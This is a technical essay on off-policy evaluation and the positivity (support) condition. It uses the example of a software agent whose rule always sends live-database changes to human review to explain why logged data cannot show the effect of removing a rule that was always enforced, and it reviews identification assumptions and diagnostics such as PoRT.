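# Why logged data cannot reveal the effect of removing a rule that was always enforced

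## The rule, the log and the question asked of it

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one way of making decisions would perform, using records of decisions made in another way. Hospitals, advertisers and online services use it when a live trial would be expensive or dangerous. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes a streaming service that recommends one item at the top of each user's home page. Before launching a new recommender, the firm uses the old one's records to estimate how often people would stream the new one's picks.

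The method has a problem when the old way of deciding included a rule that always blocked a certain action. A hospital protocol may forbid giving a drug to patients over a certain age, or a company may forbid its software to touch certain machines without a person's approval. The records may then include many cases where the rule applied, but none where anyone took the forbidden action, so they contain no outcomes from which to estimate what would happen without the rule. If the action is nearly always harmless but very rarely disastrous, the effect of removing the rule depends on those missing outcomes.

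### A million change requests

Suppose a software agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, receives 1,000,000 requests to change databases. In 980,000 of them, the database is a test copy that no customer depends on, and the agent makes the change directly. In the other 20,000, the database is live, and a rule with no exceptions sends the request to a human reviewer. The rule's owner now wants to know whether to remove it.

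The *log* records the context, action and outcome of each request. The *context* is the information the agent had when it chose the action, and the only part that matters here is whether the database is a test copy or live. The two possible *actions* are changing the database directly and sending the request to review. The *outcome* is a number, measured in units of what a direct change saves compared with a review, so a direct change to a test copy has outcome 1 and a request sent to review has outcome 0. Machine-learning papers call the outcome a reward and the arrangement a contextual bandit, in which a system receives a context, takes one action and observes the reward of only that action.

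A policy is a way of choosing actions, usually written as π(a | x), the probability that the policy takes action a in context x. The *logging policy*, π₀, is the one that produced the log, and it includes the rule. In the example it is deterministic, with π₀(direct | test) = 1, π₀(review | live) = 1 and the other two probabilities equal to zero. The *target policy*, π, is the one whose performance the owner wants to know, here the same agent without the rule. Douglas and colleagues note that other authors call the first the "behavior policy" and the second the "evaluation policy."

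"The same agent without the rule" defines a policy only if we specify what the agent does with a live database once nothing stops it. The example assumes that the agent changes every live database directly. An agent that still sometimes asked for review would be a different target policy, and the numbers below would not apply to it.

### The two values

The *value* of a policy is the average outcome per case if that policy chose every action. Write q(x, a) for the average outcome of action a in context x. Then

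V(π) = Σₓ Pr(x) Σₐ π(a | x) q(x, a),

which is an average over contexts, weighted by how often each one comes up, and within each context over the actions the policy takes there.

With the rule in force the sum has two terms. Test copies make up 98% of requests and bring 1 unit each, and live databases make up 2% and bring nothing:

V(π₀) = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98.

Without the rule, a direct change to a live database saves 1 unit as well, but with some probability p it causes an outage that costs 5,000 units. Nobody knows p. It may differ from one live request to the next, in which case p stands for the average, since the value depends on nothing else. The average outcome of a direct change to a live database is then 1 − 5,000p, and

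V(π) = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (1 − 5,000p) = 1 − 100p.

Removing the rule therefore changes the value by 0.02 − 100p per request. The change is zero when p = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. This is the *break-even harm rate*, the probability of harm per use at which the benefit of the forbidden action equals its expected damage. At this rate, the 20,000 direct changes to live databases would cause 4 outages on average. Those outages would lower the value by 20,000 units, the same amount the agent saves by skipping 20,000 reviews.

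| Probability of an outage, p | Expected outages in 20,000 live changes | Value without the rule | Compared with 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.020 better |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.4 | 0.998 | 0.018 better |
| 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 0.980 | equal |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.900 | 0.080 worse |
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 0.000 | 0.980 worse |

The owner could lose much more by removing the rule than they could gain. The gain is at most 0.02 per request, and only if direct changes never fail. If one in a hundred fails, the outages cancel out everything the agent earns on the 980,000 test copies. Yet direct changes with that failure rate would look quite safe to anyone who watched a few dozen of them.

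### Outcomes under the actions not taken

Answering the question about the rule means comparing what happened to the 20,000 live requests with what would have happened to them under another action. Statisticians handle such comparisons with *potential outcomes*. Each case has one outcome for every possible action, whether or not anyone takes it. For a change request, these are Y(direct), the outcome if the agent makes the change itself, and Y(review), the outcome if a person reviews the request first. The effect of the choice on that request is the difference between these two outcomes.

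Hernán and Robins (2020) introduce the idea in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, with two heart patients, Zeus and Hera, who both receive a transplant. Zeus dies within five days but would have lived without the operation. Hera survives, and would have survived without it too. Over those five days, the transplant killed Zeus and did not affect whether Hera survived. A hospital register would show only one death and one survival after surgery. It would not show how each patient would have fared without the transplant, which Hernán and Robins ask readers to imagine learning by divine revelation.

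The same holes run through the agent's log:

| Request | Database | Action taken | Y(direct) | Y(review) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | test | direct | 1 | unseen |
| Second | test | direct | 1 | unseen |
| Third | live | review | unseen | 0 |
| Fourth | test | direct | 1 | unseen |

Every row in any log, with or without a rule, lacks the outcome of the action not taken, because an agent cannot both make a change directly and hold it for review. Causal inference is ordinarily still possible because the value of a policy is an average, which can be estimated even though each row is missing an outcome. If the agent had sent some live requests to review and changed others directly, the ones it changed directly could stand in for the ones it sent to review, provided that three conditions held.

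### Three conditions for reading an effect from records

Hernán and Robins call them identifiability conditions. A quantity is *identified* when the conditions, together with unlimited data of the kind available, leave only one possible value for it.

The first condition is *consistency*:

if A = a, then Y = Y(a).

Here A is the action taken and Y is the outcome in the record. When the agent took an action, the outcome in the log is that action's potential outcome. This would be true by definition if actions always had a precise meaning. Hernán and Robins show how it can fail, using the effect of gaining 20 kilograms. A man might have a fatal heart attack if he gained the weight by exercising less, but not if he gained it by eating more, so "gaining 20 kilograms" has no single potential outcome. For the agent, "direct change" has to mean the same thing in the log and in the question. A change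 the agent makes with a fresh backup at hand is a different action from one it makes without a backup.

Consistency also requires that what is done in one case not affect the outcome of another. Oganisian and Roy (2020), in *A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects*, list this separately as "no interference". Their example of interference is two patients in one hospital room, where giving an antiviral drug to one lowers the other's chance of infection. Douglas and colleagues treat no interference as part of consistency, and note that it may fail on social platforms and in feeds with several slots. The running example assumes that it holds, and attributes all the damage of an outage, 5,000 units, to the request that caused the outage.

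The second condition is *no unmeasured confounding*:

Y(a) is independent of A, given X,

where X is the context in the log. Among cases with the same recorded context, the choice of action must have nothing further to do with how the cases would have turned out. Other names for it are exchangeability, ignorability and unconfoundedness. Hernán and Robins imagine doctors who prefer to give transplants to nonsmokers, in a study that has no data on smoking. The transplant patients would then do better than the rest partly because they smoke less, and no analysis of the recorded variables could separate the two causes. Nor could the investigators discover the problem from their data, because a check would require the potential outcomes that they cannot see. The condition is safe when whoever runs the system picks actions at random with known probabilities, as in the set-up that Douglas and colleagues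 study.

In the running example, the condition holds trivially. The agent's choice depends only on the type of database, which the log records. Among live databases, the agent always takes the same action, so the action cannot vary with anything missing from the log.

The third condition is *support*:

if π(a | x) > 0, then π₀(a | x) > 0,

for every context x that occurs. The logging policy must sometimes have taken each action that the target policy would take in the same context. This condition has more names than the other two. The heading for it in *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) is "Overlap/Positivity", and in *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) it is "Overlap (Common Support)". Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, use "positivity or full support". They all concern whether the log has any cases to learn from.

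The versions of positivity differ in how much they require. The textbook form, in Hernán and Robins, requires a positive probability for every action under comparison in every context. Sachdeva and colleagues require it only for actions that the target policy would take. In the agent's log, no request about a test copy ever went to review, so the textbook form fails for test copies. But the agent would not send test copies to review without the rule either, so the missing reviews do not harm the estimate. The weaker form, which matters for the value of a target policy, fails only for live databases.

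A logging policy with some randomness can easily satisfy the condition. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) gives the example of the ε-greedy policy, which usually takes the action that looks best but takes a random one with a small probability ε. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, point out that a logging policy without randomness violates the condition. This holds for any target policy that differs from it in a context that occurs. A strict rule is one way to get such a logging policy. In Hernán and Robins's medical example, doctors give a transplant to every patient in critical condition, so there are no untreated critical patients whose outcomes could show what would have happened to the others without one.

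The three conditions work together in one short chain:

E[Y(a) | X = x] = E[Y(a) | A = a, X = x] = E[Y | A = a, X = x].

The left side is the average outcome if the agent took action a in every case with context x, which is the quantity the owner wants. The first step narrows the average to cases in which the agent actually took action a, which is valid if there is no unmeasured confounding. The second step replaces potential outcomes with recorded ones, which is valid under consistency. Support ensures that the group on the right side contains cases.

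### What the log holds about p

For test copies the chain goes through. The average outcome of a direct change to a test copy is the average over 980,000 records, which is 1. For live databases the chain needs the average recorded outcome of direct changes to live databases, so the number of such records matters:

| Database | Changed directly | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy | 980,000 | 0 |
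| Live | 0 | 20,000 |

The natural estimate of p is the number of direct changes to live databases that caused an outage, divided by the total number of such changes. Both numbers are 0, so the estimate is undefined. The agent had no opportunity to cause an outage this way, so its record would look the same whether p were 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 2. The owner can still truthfully report that the agent never brought down a live database in a million requests, which is easy to mistake for evidence of safety. Zero outages in 20,000 direct changes would be some evidence that p is small, but the agent made no such changes.

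The 980,000 successful changes to test copies are not enough on their own to estimate p. They record direct changes in a context where a mistake cannot take down a customer's service, whereas p concerns the context where it can. Applying the success rate from one to the other requires an assumption that the log does not contain. Another million requests under the same rule would not help, because they would add only to the two cells that already have entries and leave the lower left one at zero.

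## Why more data from the same log does not help

The log records no direct changes to live databases, so the obvious estimate of p is 0 divided by 0. No cleverer method can recover p from the million records either, however long the log is. We can prove this with two imaginary worlds that differ in p.

### Two worlds with the same log

In the safe world, p = 0, so a direct change never takes down a live database. In the risky world, p = 1/1,000. Everything else, including the rule, matches the running example in both worlds.

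Take any particular log of n requests, with contexts x₁ to xₙ, actions a₁ to aₙ and outcomes y₁ to yₙ. If requests arrive independently of each other, the probability of getting exactly this log is

Pr(log) = ∏ᵢ Pr(xᵢ) π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) Pr(yᵢ | xᵢ, aᵢ).

The probability of a log is a product with three factors for each request: how often its context comes up, how often the logging policy takes that action there, and how likely the outcome is. The number p affects only the probability of an outcome after a direct change to a live database. The logging policy makes such a change with probability zero, so any log containing one has probability zero in both the safe world and the risky one. For any other log, p does not appear in the product. Every possible log is therefore equally probable in both worlds.

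Any method of estimating what the value would be without the rule uses only the log and perhaps some random numbers. If these inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, so do the estimates. The correct value is 1.00 in the safe world and 0.90 in the risky one, so no estimate can be less than 0.05 away from both. A method that comes that close 90% of the time in the safe world can do so at most 10% of the time in the risky one. Every method is therefore off by 0.05 or more at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds.

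A method that uses the log to recommend whether to remove the rule has the same problem. It recommends removal equally often in the safe world, where removal gains 0.02 per request, and in the risky world, where removal loses 0.08.

The argument holds for every n and every other pair of values of p. Even p = 1, where removing the rule would lower the value to −99 per request, would produce the same logs. So neither p nor the value without the rule is identified. When a quantity is not identified, "even an infinite amount of data would not reveal the true value" (Gustafson, 2020, *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*).

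### Why this is not sampling error

More data does reduce sampling error, which comes from having seen only some of the cases. Suppose the rule had let through one in a hundred live requests at random, and the agent had changed those databases directly. The owner could then estimate p from the share of these changes that caused an outage. The table gives the standard error of that estimate (roughly its typical distance from the true value) for p = 1/1,000.

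| Requests in the log | Direct live changes if 1 in 100 gets through | Standard error of the value | Direct live changes under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 10 billion | 2,000,000 | 0.0022 | 0 |

Under the leaky rule, a million requests would do little to distinguish the risky world from the safe one, because even in the risky world 200 direct changes would pass without an outage about 82% of the time. A hundred million requests would distinguish them, since the risky world would produce about 20 outages and the safe world none. Under the strict rule, the number of direct changes stays at zero in every row, so there is no estimate of p for more data to improve.

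### When the logging policy looks at the context

In *Exploration Scavenging* (2008), Langford, Strehl and Wortman proved a general result of this kind while working on internet advertising logs. They call it "hopeless" to evaluate a policy that always takes an action the logging policy never takes. Their first theorem concerns a less obvious case, in which the logging policy takes every action often.

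The theorem states that there are two contextual bandit problems, D and D′, with two actions each, a target policy h and a logging policy π such that:

- π depends on the current context and takes each action with probability 1/2 overall;
- logs made by π in D are statistically indistinguishable from logs made by π in D′;
- the value of h differs between D and D′ by 1.

Rewards in their set-up lie between 0 and 1, so no larger difference is possible.

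The proof is a small example. The context x is 0 or 1, equally often. The logging policy always takes the action with the same number as the context, π(x) = x, and the target policy always takes the other one, h(x) = 1 − x. The rewards are as follows:

| Context | Action | Policy that takes it | Reward in D | Reward in D′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | logging | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | target | 0 | 1 |
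| 1 | 1 | logging | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | target | 0 | 1 |

In both problems, the logged reward is 0 whenever the context is 0 and 1 whenever the context is 1. The target policy would receive no reward in D and the maximum reward in D′.

An action's overall frequency in the log does not show that an estimate is reliable. The agent made 980,000 direct changes, 98% of all its requests, and every one was in a context where the rule did not apply. But the theorem does not rule out every logging policy that depends on the context. The leaky rule depends on it and still gives each action some chance of being taken in a live database.

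Nor does a logging policy have to be random. Suppose the agent had changed the database directly on every odd-numbered request and asked for review on every even-numbered one, without checking what kind of database it was. This policy is deterministic, yet about 10,000 live databases would have received direct changes, and nothing about those databases would have influenced which ones did. Langford and colleagues show that such a log is usable if the choice of action does not depend on the current context (it may depend on earlier events) and each action comes up often enough. Their estimator is

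V̂(h) = Σₜ rₜ · 1[h(xₜ) = aₜ] / T(aₜ),

where rₜ is the reward in round t, T(a) is the number of rounds in which the log has action a, and the bracket equals 1 if the target policy would have taken the logged action and 0 otherwise. With k actions and T rounds, the error is at most

Σₐ √(2 ln(2kT/δ) / T(a))

with probability at least 1 − δ. If every action keeps at least a fixed share of the log, the error goes to zero as the log grows.

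For the odd-even agent, with a million requests and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.017 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. But the agent's outcomes range from −4,999 to 1, so the bound is about 85 units per request. That is far too loose to settle a question about 0.02 units, even though enough data from this log, unlike the real one, would eventually make it possible to answer.

A log can also be usable if several deterministic policies took turns. Langford and colleagues consider a company that has rotated through K advertising policies. Each may depend on the context, provided that the choice of which policy was running at a given time did not. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, give the simplest case. A system that always shows one advertisement on Monday and always another on Tuesday is equivalent to one that picks between them at random,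 if both days bring equally many visits of the same kind. What counts is the average of the policies in force over the period,

π(a | x) = (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(a | x),

and their accuracy guarantee requires this average to stay above some positive threshold for every action the target policy would take.

The agent's owner may well have logs from perhaps ten versions of the software over the years. But if all ten ran under the rule, each had zero probability of making a direct change to a live database, so the average probability across the versions is also zero.

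### What happens to a prior belief

Perhaps the owner does not start from complete ignorance. Software engineers have some idea of how often unreviewed changes cause outages, and Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine such beliefs with a log. The belief before seeing the data is the *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of p. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, set out the rule for updating it:

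posterior ∝ likelihood × prior.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, regarded as a function of the unknown quantity. For the agent's log it is

L(p) = 0.98^980,000 × 0.02^20,000, for every p from 0 to 1.

This number is extremely small, but it is the same for every p. Multiplying the prior by a constant and rescaling it so that the probabilities add up to 1 leaves it unchanged. The result still holds if the owner is also unsure about other things, such as the share of live databases, as long as the prior treats p as independent of them.

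Suppose the owner's prior for p is Beta(1, 999). A Beta(α, β) distribution has mean α/(α + β), here 1/1,000, and after m direct changes with s outages it becomes Beta(α + s, β + m − s). The actual log contains no direct changes, so m = 0 and s = 0, and after a million records the distribution is still Beta(1, 999). The owner's probability that p is below the break-even harm rate of 1 in 5,000 also stays at 18%. If the agent had instead made 20,000 direct changes to live databases without an outage, the distribution would have become Beta(1, 20,999), with a mean of 1 in 21,000.

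A colleague with the prior Beta(1, 9,999) expects one outage in 10,000 changes and estimates the value without the rule at 0.99, while the owner estimates it at 0.90. Based on these averages, the colleague would remove the rule and the owner would keep it. Two Bayesians who disagree can ordinarily collect data until their posteriors converge, but no amount of data collected under this rule would bring these two posteriors closer.

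Bayesian statisticians have differed over how much this matters. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) cite a 1971 remark by Dennis Lindley that a lack of identification "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach." That is true of the computation, which returns a proper distribution. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that the analysis is always possible with a proper prior, but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch," because for some quantities the prior and the posterior are identical. A report that gives a "posterior mean after a million records" can therefore mislead readers into thinking that the records contributed something. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) uses a Beta(2, 2) prior that stays Beta(2, 2) to show that a posterior can be well behaved even though its parameter is not identified.

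Gustafson gives a medical example in which the data identify only part of the answer. Researchers took blood from 787 people to estimate how common HIV was. Of the results, 699 were negative, 52 were positive and 36 were missing. If we assume nothing about why results are missing, and start with a uniform prior for the share of positives among them, the posterior for that share is uniform whatever the data. Recruiting more people would make the identified part of the estimate more precise but leave the share of positives among the missing results as uncertain as before.

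The condition that the prior be independent matters because, as Gustafson notes, data can carry indirect information about an unidentified quantity if its possible values depend on identified ones. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a prior linking identified and unidentified quantities can make the data informative about both.

The owner might believe, for instance, that direct changes fail ten times as often on live databases as on test copies. With a flat prior for the failure rate on test copies and 980,000 test changes without a failure, p is then about 1 in 98,000, far below break-even. If the owner instead believes that changes fail a thousand times as often on live databases, the same records give a p of about 1 in 980, well above break-even. The log supplies only the failure rate on test copies, so whether p is above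 break-even depends on a multiplier that comes entirely from the owner.

### Assumptions that restore identification

The two-worlds proof works only if both worlds are possible. If the owner knows something that excludes one world from every such pair, the value may be identified even without support.

Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?*, turned this observation into an exact criterion. They ask when unlimited data identify the average treatment effect, the average difference in outcome between two actions. Consider any two descriptions of the world that the assumptions permit, each with its own distribution of contexts and outcomes and its own way of assigning actions. At least one of the following must hold:

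1. the two give the same average outcome;
2. they give different distributions of contexts;
3. they give some recorded combination of context and outcome a different probability.

Cai and colleagues prove that the effect can be identified if and only if any two permitted worlds that differ in the effect also differ in the data. The safe and risky worlds differ in the effect but produce the same data, so an owner who permits both cannot identify it.

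Cai and colleagues then apply the criterion to cases with no unmeasured confounding but incomplete support. Each action must still occur in some sizeable region of contexts, because if everyone or no one receives a treatment, its effect cannot be identified. Outside that region, identification depends on a restriction on outcomes. If two permitted distributions of contexts and outcomes coincide over a sizeable region and have the same contexts overall, they must also have the same average outcome. Polynomials meet this condition, because two polynomials that coincide on an interval coincide everywhere. So the effect is identified if the average outcome of each action is a polynomial function of the context, whatever the degree. This covers regression discontinuity designs, in which a case receives the treatment exactly when it satisfies a fixed rule, such as scoring above a cut-off. According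 to Cai and colleagues, earlier results for the average effect in these designs required the function to be a straight line.

The running example has only two contexts, so there is no curve to extend. Suppose instead that the log recorded the size of each database, and the rule sent every database over 100 gigabytes to review. The log would show the average outcome of a direct change at every size up to 100. If that outcome is a polynomial in size, its values below the cut-off determine its values above it. (With a finite log, a small error in the fitted curve below 100 can become a large one at 1,000.) If no direct change below the cut-off ever fails, the polynomial is constant, and p = 0 for the large databases too. But the log would be the same if databases over 100 gigabytes ran on a different kind of server, on which one direct change in a thousand caused an outage. Only the assumption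 that the outcome is a polynomial rules this out.

Knowledge of the causal mechanism can also stand in for support. Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*, work with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to their effects and a missing arrow means no direct influence. The usual method compares cases with the same context, and needs the action to occur in every context. An alternative, the front-door formula, applies when the action affects the outcome only through some recorded intermediate event z:

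P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

Here do(x) means that every case gets action x. The formula first calculates how often x leads to z, then how often z leads to y, averaging over the actions x′ in the data. In one example from Hwang and colleagues, a background variable has three equally common values, and the treatment never occurs at one of them. The usual formula fails in this example, but the front-door formula still gives the effect. The front-door formula requires x to occur somewhere in the data, and it is safe to use if every intermediate event that can follow x also occurs under the other actions.

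For the agent, z could be a faulty change reaching the database. Suppose 1 in 2,000 direct changes to test copies is faulty, and half of the faulty changes that reviewers miss bring down the live database. Multiplying the two rates gives p = 1/4,000 without any direct changes to a live database. This is correct only if the agent makes faults equally often on test and live databases, and if a fault does the same damage whether or not a reviewer has seen the change. If reviewers catch the worst faults and miss only milder ones, the second condition fails and the true p is higher.

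If reviewers catch every faulty change, the formula lacks a needed input, because the log has no record of what a fault does to a live database. Hwang and colleagues construct two models of this situation, where an intermediate event never occurs under one of the actions. The models produce identical data, but one of the probabilities needed for the answer is 0.1 in one model and 0.4 in the other.

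In all these cases, the restriction supplies the missing knowledge, so an owner who relies on one needs a reason to believe it. Data can sometimes refute a restriction, as when outcomes below 100 gigabytes follow a curve instead of the assumed straight line. But even if the outcomes lie on a perfect line up to 100 gigabytes, the log gives no evidence that the line continues, because it contains no data beyond that point. Cai and colleagues say that the available data cannot test their assumptions about outcomes, so nobody can choose an estimator by checking which assumption holds.

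A statistical comparison between models can nevertheless appear to test an assumption about missing results when it does not. Gustafson compared two models of the HIV data. One assumed that results were missing at random, which lets the data determine how common HIV is, and the other did not have that restriction. The Bayes factor was 3.73 in favour of the restriction, enough to raise its probability from 50% to 79%. But the only data that affect this factor are the number of participants and the number of missing results, so it would have been the same if all 751 known results had been positive. It favoured the restriction because the unrestricted model's prior made a missing share near one half more likely than a share near 5%, and the actual share was 4.6%. The comparison tested how well each model predicted the number of missing results, which reveals nothing about what those results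 were.

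## Checking which outcomes the log lacks

Before relying on an assumption about p, the owner has to know that p is missing from the log. In the running example, the owner can see this in a table with four cells. A real log may hold dozens of facts about each request, and the rule may be only one of several reasons why the agent never took some action in some context. An audit can find these missing combinations of context and action before anyone fits a model. It doesn't use the outcomes, so the owner cannot use it to pick the question whose answer they like best.

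### Listing and counting the choices

The first step is to write down the target policy. "Remove the review rule" could mean that the agent changes every live database directly, or that it still asks for review when a change would delete data. Evaluating each policy requires different outcomes from the log.

Writing the policy down can also show that part of the question makes no sense. For example, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, consider the average effect of pregnancy on heart disease in everyone in the United States, many of whom cannot become pregnant.

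The second step is to list every pair of context and action that the target policy would use. The context has to include everything that influenced both the logged choices and the outcomes, or there will be unmeasured confounding. The list should come from the policy, because a list compiled from the log would omit any pairs the log lacks.

The third step is to count how often each pair occurs in the log. In the running example, the target policy uses only two pairs, and one of them, a direct change to a live database, never occurs.

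The *missing mass*, which technical papers also call support divergence, is the share of the target policy's choices that have no support in the log. Here it is 2%. Even a small missing mass can greatly affect the policy's value. The value without the rule is 1 − 100p, so these 2% of requests could put it anywhere between 1 and −99.

The count has to define the action the same way the target policy does. That policy would change live databases without a person checking first, so the count should include only unchecked changes. A search for "changes to live databases" would return thousands of checked changes, because reviewers presumably approved most of the 20,000 live requests and those changes then went ahead. Nearly all of these records would show no outage, and the empty cell would wrongly appear to contain data.

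### Structural and chance gaps

The fourth step is to find out which of two causes left a cell empty. A *structural gap* is a lack of support that the rule itself causes, so the cell stays empty however large the log is. A *chance gap* arises when the logging policy could have taken the action but happened not to, so a larger log can fill it. Zivich and colleagues describe a structural gap as a problem of identifiability and a chance gap as a problem of estimability.

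Zivich and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up sample of 246 people, sorted into four groups by two background variables. In one group, all 15 people took the action under study. The sample might come from a population in which everyone in that group has to take the action, or from one in which 1% of the group don't take it. In the second case, 15 people drawn from the group would all have taken the action 86% of the time, though Zivich and colleagues call the analyst "unlucky". Since the counts fit both populations, the analyst can decide between them only by knowing how people came to take the action.

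A larger log with no direct changes narrows the possibilities, but it doesn't prove that the agent never bypasses review. If the agent bypassed review in 1 of every 100 live requests, the owner would almost certainly see some direct changes among 20,000 requests. If it did so in 1 of every 6,700, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. At that rate, a log ten times as long would contain about 30 direct changes, but it would contain none if the rule were always enforced.

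The owner therefore has to read the rule and find out when it came into force, which requests it covers, whether anyone can override it, and what the agent does when the review system is down. If the program that carries out changes refuses every unreviewed change to a live database, and nobody can override it, the probability of a direct change is exactly zero. If the rule is only a line in a manual, someone has probably ignored it at some point.

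Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, argue that true structural gaps are extremely rare. Even where a treatment is illegal or doctors have a strong medical reason to avoid it, someone may break the rule, so the probability of treatment is very low but not zero. Zivich and colleagues make the same point about patients with a penicillin allergy, who may be given penicillin by mistake. They still count this as a structural gap, because their definition requires the probability to stay above some positive threshold. Ring and Schomaker's argument fits doctors better than software, which can refuse an action every time. Even where it fits, violations may be too rare to help. If the agent bypassed review once in a million live requests, the owner would need a log of about 50 million requests to see one direct change.

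The owner's options depend on the cause of the gap. With a chance gap, the owner can wait for more data or fit a model that estimates the missing outcomes from similar cases. Waiting won't fill a structural gap, so the owner needs an assumption from outside the log.

### Checks for logs with many variables

If the context included twenty yes-or-no facts, there would be 1,048,576 possible contexts, more than the number of requests in the agent's log. Most cells would then be empty or nearly empty by chance, which would make the structural gap hard to spot. *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reviews ways to assess how badly missing support threatens an estimate, and *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Porter, 2011) explains them in more detail.

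One check is to estimate the probability of each action in each context, called the propensity score, and look for values near zero. This can reveal a gap, but it does not measure how much the gap distorts an estimate. The result can also depend on the software's settings. Zivich and colleagues consider fitting a random forest, a common machine-learning method, to their sample of 246 people. If each final group in the forest must contain at least ten people, the group of 15 gets ordinary-looking probabilities. If the minimum is five, the forest can estimate a probability of zero within the group of 15, and calculating the effect then fails because it requires dividing by zero.

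A second check is to examine the weights in importance weighting, which multiplies each logged outcome by the ratio of the target policy's probability of the action to the logging policy's. If the rule had let through 1 in 100 live requests, each direct change to a live database would have a weight of 100, and the owner could see that the estimate depended on a few records. The strict rule leaves no such records. Every direct change to a test copy has a weight of 1 and every review has a weight of 0, so no weight looks extreme. Porter describes how, in general, the variance of the estimate can go down while its bias rises rapidly as the number of cases with the needed action falls from a few to none. Someone who looks only for large weights will miss the gap, although the average weight would reveal it.

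Petersen and colleagues also present the *parametric bootstrap*, which tries to measure the bias by simulation:

1. Fit a model of the contexts, actions and outcomes to the log.
2. Treat the fitted model as if it were the real world, and calculate the target quantity in it exactly.
3. Simulate many logs from the model.
4. Apply the chosen estimator to each simulated log, and subtract the exact answer from the average estimate.

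Porter calls the result optimistic because the simulation largely removes error from fitting the wrong model. She recommends it as a "red flag", not as an accurate measure of bias.

With a structural gap, the bootstrap can get even the sign of the bias wrong. Suppose the owner fits a model in which direct changes always succeed, since all 980,000 in the log did. Under this model, the value without the rule is 1.00. The simulated logs, like the real one, contain no direct changes to live databases, so importance weighting gives about 0.98, which the bootstrap measures as 0.02 too low. If the real p is 1 in 1,000, the real value is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.08 too high. If the owner instead took the value of 1.00 straight from the fitted model, the bootstrap would show a bias of zero, because it would be comparing the model with itself.

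Ring and Schomaker also object that the bootstrap works only after the analyst has chosen an estimator, and that it does not show how to change the question so that the data can answer it. A method that identifies the unsupported group is more useful for this purpose. They mention PoRT (positivity regression tree), which searches for groups of cases that almost always or almost never received the treatment. It uses regression trees, which repeatedly split the cases by their recorded characteristics. It tries one characteristic at a time and then pairs of them. With the default settings, it flags any group that makes up at least 5% of the sample if fewer than 5% of its members received the treatment or fewer than 5% went without it.

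PoRT's developers reanalysed four published medical studies, including one on barbiturates and mortality in 1,088 intensive-care patients with brain injuries. The original investigators had excluded patients over 70, for whom barbiturates were not recommended. PoRT flagged nine problem groups, and medical experts judged six of them plausible. One consisted of 732 patients who had not received osmotherapy, which doctors try before barbiturates, so most of the sample were unlikely to receive barbiturates. Leaving out the main problem groups reduced the sample to 173 patients and lowered the odds ratio for death from 2.2 to 1.9.

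The other three studies concerned kidney transplants:

- In the first, hospitals rarely gave kidneys from marginal donors to recipients under 30. PoRT found these 391 recipients, but leaving them out did not change the estimated hazard ratio of 1.3.
- The second evaluated machines that preserve donor kidneys. The investigators had excluded recipients under 45 because they expected a lack of support, but PoRT did not flag that group. It found that four hospitals had hardly used the machines before 2014. Including the younger recipients and leaving out the groups that PoRT flagged changed the hazard ratio from 0.9 to 0.8.
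- In the last study, of 383 elderly recipients, PoRT found no gaps.

The results depend on the thresholds. In the barbiturate study, 5.1% of patients without raised pressure in the skull received the drug, so the search did not flag the whole group, only subgroups defined by additional characteristics. With a threshold of 1% instead of 5%, the search no longer flagged the young kidney recipients. It also cannot distinguish a structural gap from a chance gap, because it uses only the counts.

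PoRT's default settings would miss the gap in the agent's log, because requests involving live databases make up only 2% of the total and PoRT requires a group to make up at least 5%. If PoRT flagged anything, it would flag the lack of reviews among test copies, which doesn't matter because the target policy would not send those requests to review. An owner auditing a rule for rare cases should lower the minimum group size and test only for the actions that the target policy would take.

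### When the action or the context is a quantity

Counting cells does not work for a quantity such as a drug dose or the size of a database, because hardly any two cases have exactly the same value. Ring and Schomaker instead count nearby cases, giving less weight to those further away. For each case, they work out which action the target policy would take, and then add up how much each logged case could help to predict the outcome. They call the total the number of *effective data points*. With a bell-shaped weighting and a single dimension, it is

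EDPᵢ = Σⱼ 2^(−(dᵢⱼ/h)²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between case i, as the target policy would treat it, and logged case j. The analyst chooses h, the distance at which a logged case counts as half a data point.

Suppose again that the rule sends every database over 100 gigabytes to review, and that the log contains a thousand direct changes to databases of exactly 100 gigabytes. If h is 20 gigabytes, these changes count as 841 effective data points for a 110-gigabyte database but only 0.00003 for a 200-gigabyte one.

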